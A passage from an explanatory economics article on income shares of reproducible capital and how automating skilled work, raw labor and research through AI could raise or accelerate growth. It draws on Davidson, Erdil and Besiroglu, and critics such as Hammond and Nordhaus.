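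| South Korea | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Sweden | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Japan | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Canada | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Germany | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Russia | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The average is 0.65, close to the familiar two thirds, but the range is wide. Although physical capital's share is well below one third in the United States, the country's figure is within the minimum-wage range because human capital's share is higher than in the 1992 calculation.

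Like minimum wages, McDonald's wages are an imperfect measure of the value of raw labor, because they also depend on labor laws and local bargaining and because McDonald's employees are not entirely unskilled. Land values are also uncertain, because the World Bank assumes that urban land is worth 24% as much as physical capital in every country.

Sturgill concluded that the income shares of reproducible factors, physical and human capital, rise with economic development. The evidence is better for physical capital, where it covers 31 countries, than for human capital, where it covers ten. Human capital's share has a statistically significant relationship with income only if Germany is left out.

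Sturgill's conclusion about development accounting is less convincing. Letting the shares vary between countries reduced the part of income differences explained by productivity from 55% to 23%. But when exponents vary, the result depends on the units in which capital is measured. Sturgill's figures imply that physical capital contributes 5.3 times as much to output per worker in Norway as in Canada if capital per worker is measured in dollars, but only 2.2 times as much if it is measured in thousands of dollars. This problem does not arise when every country has the same exponent, because the units then cancel out.

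Even labor's total share depends on how economists treat the income of the self-employed, which is partly a wage and partly a return on their equipment. Dividing employees' pay by GDP counts all of this income as capital income, which understates labor's share, especially in poor countries. Sturgill assumed that self-employment income splits between labor and capital in the same proportions as corporate income, and estimated labor's share in the United States at 0.68. The reproducible share, S, changes little with labor's share. If labor's share were 60% instead of two thirds, and all other income went to reproducible capital, the minimum-wage calculation would give an S of 0.70 to 0.82 instead of 0.67 to 0.80.

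### When an income share differs from an exponent

These calculations all measure who receives income, while the growth model depends on how output responds to inputs. The two are equal only if each input earns what its last unit adds to output and there are no spillovers.

Market power violates the first condition. Suppose the true exponents are one third for capital and two thirds for labor, but firms charge 20% more than their costs. Labor then receives 56% of income, because part of what it produces goes to profits. An economist who assigns the other 44% to capital will overstate α by 11 percentage points. A similar error can arise for schooling if employers use diplomas to identify people who were already able. Graduates then earn more even if their education added nothing to output, and the estimate of β is too high.

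Spillovers like those in Frankel's model have the opposite effect. Sturgill estimates that reproducible inputs, meaning machines and skills, receive 73% of income in the United States. For their combined exponent to reach one, spillovers would have to add 0.27, equivalent to more than a third of their current share.

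## What the share implies when AI replaces labor

In a 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, Davidson argues that AI could turn labor into a reproducible input. For most of the past 10,000 years, he argues, more output allowed more people to survive, and they came up with more ideas, which raised output again. In the late nineteenth century, families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. More output no longer led to more people, and growth in the leading economies has been roughly constant since about 1900. Machines that could do any job would restore the feedback loop, because an economy can invest output in building more machines.

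Davidson's source list does not include the 1992 paper. The main calibration uses a capital share of 0.4, taken from recent income data, and excludes human capital from reproducible inputs. The 1992 model is still useful because it separates skill from raw labor, so it can be used to show which kind of automation changes the reproducible share, S.

### Replacing skill and replacing raw labor

The derivation below extends the 1992 production function to automation. It does not come from Mankiw and colleagues or from Davidson.

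Suppose machines take over a fraction m of the work that skill does. That part of the exponent on human capital moves to physical capital:

Y = K^(α+mβ) H^((1−m)β) (AL)^(1−α−β)

The exponents on K and H still add up to α + β, so S does not change. If α and β are both 1/3 and machines take on half the work done by human skill, the exponent on K rises to 1/2, the exponent on H falls to 1/6, and S is still 2/3.

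Now suppose that machines take over a fraction f of the work of raw labor, whose exponent is 1 − S. The new reproducible share is S + f(1 − S), which leaves raw labor with

(1 − f)(1 − S)

With a constant population, long-run growth is g_A/(1 − S), where g_A is the growth rate of all-purpose productivity. Automating a fraction f of raw labor raises it to g_A/[(1 − f)(1 − S)], which is the old growth rate multiplied by 1/(1 − f). This multiplier doesn't depend on the starting share, so automating half of raw labor doubles long-run growth and automating 90% multiplies it by ten, whether S starts at 0.4 or 0.8. Automating all raw labor brings S to one from any starting point.

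This result assumes a fixed g_A. If labor-augmenting technology instead grows at a fixed rate g, growth per person eventually returns to g after any partial automation. The derivation also assumes an elasticity of substitution of one, so that income shares stay fixed as machines accumulate.

The higher growth rate can take a very long time to arrive. Consider an economy with S at 2/3, productivity growth of 1% and depreciation of 3%, which grows at 3% a year. If machines take over 90% of raw labor, its long-run growth rate rises to 30%. But if the change does not raise output immediately, growth is 3.9% at first, about 7% after fifty years and about 11% after a century. Capital has to become much more productive before the economy can grow at 30%, and that happens slowly when productivity grows by only 1% a year.

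The conclusion that replacing skill leaves S unchanged depends on the 1992 assumption that investment can increase skill indefinitely. Davidson doubts this because people have "finite minds and lifespans", and each new engineer has to be trained from the beginning. If schooling has already reached its practical limit, only physical capital counts as reproducible and S is 1/3. Moving skilled work to machines, which can be copied once trained, would then raise S to 2/3 and double long-run growth before any machine had replaced raw labor. Full automation leads to S = 1 on either view. The two views differ on the effect of partial automation, in which AI learns skilled work such as accounting and programming but not raw labor such as cleaning.

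### What a machine worker costs

Growth could be slow even with a reproducible share of one or an elasticity of substitution above one, which Davidson identifies as the tipping point in many models. With an elasticity above one, capital can raise output without limit even if the number of workers is fixed, but only if the economy can keep adding capital.

Suppose capital earns a third of income and is worth three years' output. An extra unit of capital then adds a ninth of a unit of output a year. Even if machines were perfect substitutes for workers, at today's productivity the return on further machines would stay at one ninth. An economy that invested 25% of that return would add less than 3% to its capital each year. If 5% of its capital wore out each year, growth would eventually stop. Sustained growth therefore requires machines that are cheap relative to the work they do, as well as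 able to replace workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate how cheap. They take a model with constant returns and no technical progress, in which investment can add to the stock of AI workers as well as to ordinary capital. Growth exceeds 30% a year if the cost of an AI system that does one person's work is below

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the saving rate. They put the human brain's computation at about 10^15 operations a second, a rate that would cost about $15,000 per worker on the hardware of the time. At that price a saving rate of 20% is enough, which is within the historical range for Western countries. This growth is explosive in Davidson's sense but not accelerating.

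The estimate assumes that AI software matches the brain's efficiency and that depreciation is far below 30% a year. The second assumption is generous for computer chips. If AI workers and other capital both wore out at 20% a year, the economy would have to save about a third of its output.

Trammell and Korinek also find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even if research were not automated. Wages could rise or fall, because workers would receive a much smaller share of a much larger output.

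### When growth accelerates

For growth to keep accelerating, technology has to improve faster as the economy expands. Davidson adapts a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which capital helps to produce ideas as well as goods. If the other inputs to research are fixed, technology grows at a rate proportional to

K^κ / A^(1−φ)

The exponent κ measures how much capital contributes to research, and φ describes how existing knowledge affects the difficulty of new discoveries. At φ = −2, each time A doubles, the next 1% improvement takes eight times as much research input.

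Technology accelerates if the top of this fraction grows faster than the bottom, so that κ times the growth rate of capital exceeds 1 − φ times the growth rate of technology. When capital and output grow in step, capital grows at g_A/(1 − α). Substituting that rate gives Davidson's condition:

κ/(1 − α) > 1 − φ

(Davidson links to a corrected proof by Philip Trammell, who found an error in the original.)

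Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated φ at −2.1 from about eighty years of US data. Davidson rounds this to −2, so the left side has to exceed 3. With a capital share of 0.4 in both production and research, the left side is only 0.67. The share would have to exceed 0.75. In 2021, Davidson thought this was unlikely within a couple of decades but possible by 2100.

If research is fully automated, κ is one and the threshold is lower. With φ at −2.1, the condition becomes 1/(1 − α) > 3.1, so α has to exceed about 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at the same figure. Its closeness to the two-thirds from the 1992 model is a coincidence, since the threshold comes from the difficulty of finding new ideas and the 1992 estimate comes from differences in income between countries. Erdil and Besiroglu also apply the threshold to an economy in which AI has already made labor reproducible. They would expect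 the exponent in that economy to be near one, since doubling every machine and every AI worker should roughly double output, but they argue that growth would accelerate even if the exponent were as low as 0.68.

The table uses three values for α: Davidson's capital share, the 1992 regression estimate of 0.59, and two-thirds. The last two columns use the formula for S derived above to give the fraction of the remaining labor that machines would have to take over before growth accelerated.

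| Share used for α | Same share in research (must exceed 3) | Research fully automated (must exceed 3.1) | Labor to automate, same share in research | Labor to automate, research fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 58% | 46% |
| 0.59 | 1.44 | 2.44 | 39% | 21% |
| 0.67 | 2.03 | 3.03 | 24% | 2% |

None of the three shares meets either condition without further automation. The starting share matters much more here than it did for long-run growth with steady productivity, because an economy that starts nearer the threshold needs less automation to cross it. With a share of 0.67 and automated research, rounding φ from −2.1 to −2 is enough to put the economy just over the threshold.

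The two higher figures probably do not belong in this test. They count skills as an input that grows in step with output forever, which is implausible because people's lives are finite. The growth record also provides some evidence against this assumption. Research relies mostly on skilled people and equipment, so if skills are fully reproducible, κ is already close to one. Some estimates of S from US income shares are above 0.7, which would put the country past the 0.68 threshold even without AI. Yet growth in US income per person has shown no sign of accelerating for over a century. Either skills do not accumulate as the 1992 model assumes, or ideas become harder to find even faster than Bloom's estimate implies. For this test, 0.4 is the safer starting point.

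Automating research does less if production still depends on human workers. When capital and labor are poor substitutes in making goods, Davidson finds that full automation of research leads to accelerating growth only if φ is above zero, well above the estimate of −2.1. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that automating research may not transform growth by itself. Davidson replies that automated researchers could work on automating production too.

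A single φ for the whole economy may also be misleading. Davidson cites estimates of about 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software, where progress has been much easier to sustain. If φ were 0.85 everywhere, a capital share of just 0.13 in production and research would be enough for acceleration. φ is much lower for the economy as a whole, but a few sectors with high returns to research could speed up progress in the others, especially if they make AI cheaper.

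*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea in a model with two feedback loops. Research in each sector improves technology, which makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates, which the paper calls "explosive", if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

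A simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress fully automates software research and automates 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite, within six years. Automating 5% of labor would raise a reproducible share of 0.4 only to 0.43, so an economy-wide share close to one cannot explain this result. It must come mostly from the feedback from software research. The simulation assumes that research is fully automated, so the six years are not a forecast of when a singularity will happen.

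### Land and other fixed inputs

If production needs land or minerals, automating all labor still leaves S below one. Davidson considers an economy in which land has an exponent of 0.1 and technology improves only capital. After full automation, output is proportional to (AK)^0.9, and in the long run

growth = 0.9 × (g_A + growth)

so growth is nine times g_A, which here is the growth rate of capital-augmenting technology. With a capital share of 0.4 and no further automation, it would be two-thirds of g_A. If this technology improves by 2% a year, automation raises growth from 1.3% to 18%.

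That is extraordinarily fast, though it is neither accelerating nor above 30%. It is also sensitive to the exponent on land. Growth would be 38% with an exponent of 0.05 and under 5% with an exponent of 0.3. Faster-improving technology would make up for some of this. In a related model by Robin Hanson, where the productivity of computers doubles every two years, full automation raises growth from 4.3% to 45%.

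Land is less of an obstacle once research is automated as well. With both α and κ at 0.9, the left side of the acceleration condition is 9, well above the threshold of 3. But this calculation assumes that land's exponent stays fixed as capital accumulates. If machines are a poor substitute for land or energy, the share of income going to these inputs will rise as they become relatively scarcer, and growth will slow. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that such bottlenecks are a serious uncertainty, but complain that critics rarely work out how much growth they would allow.

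### Tasks that machines cannot do

Aghion, Jones and Jones raise a similar problem for labor. They model production as a set of essential tasks, where doing one extremely well cannot make up for doing another badly. Davidson gives the example of a cheese sandwich: if machines make the bread and the cheese but a person has to put them together, sandwiches can be made no faster than that person can assemble them.

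When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, tasks that only humans can do can limit output. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and people spend 10% of their income on these tasks. If the amount of human work is fixed, output can rise at most tenfold, even with unlimited machines for everything else. As machine-made goods become abundant, their prices fall and human work takes a growing share of income. Capital's share would eventually fall toward zero, even though machines did nearly all the work. This result fits poorly with the derivation from the 1992 model, in which each automated task permanently raises the reproducible share.

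Even so, a tenfold rise in output allows almost nine years of growth at 30% a year. Davidson argues more generally that a few hard-to-automate tasks prevent growth from increasing forever, but do not rule out a period of very rapid growth before they become a bottleneck. The speed of that growth would depend on how quickly machines take over the other tasks. In their 2026 paper, Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough.

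Davidson also questions whether the remaining tasks would stay essential. Firms could reorganize their work to avoid them. Some people will want a human priest or carer, but a group without that preference could grow faster. Governments are unlikely to let spending on weapons and natural resources fall to almost nothing while their rivals keep buying. If the share of spending on automated tasks stays constant, the elasticity is effectively one again and the earlier thresholds apply. These arguments are reasonable, but they concern what people and governments would choose to do, and growth data from before AI cannot settle them.

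Samuel Hammond's broader criticism, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), is that Davidson's report and the Erdil and Besiroglu paper are "useful as thought experiments but limited methodologically". Erdil and Besiroglu partly concede this, writing that predicting explosive growth means extending economic models beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth at more than one in three if AI could do all human work.

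Some of the models' predictions can be checked before then. William Nordhaus proposed seven tests of whether the US economy was heading toward explosive growth, using measures such as productivity, wages and capital's share of income. On data up to about 2014, the results of five tests were evidence against it, and the other two suggested it was about a century away. Davidson took this as evidence against explosive growth before 2040, but not against explosive growth later in the century.
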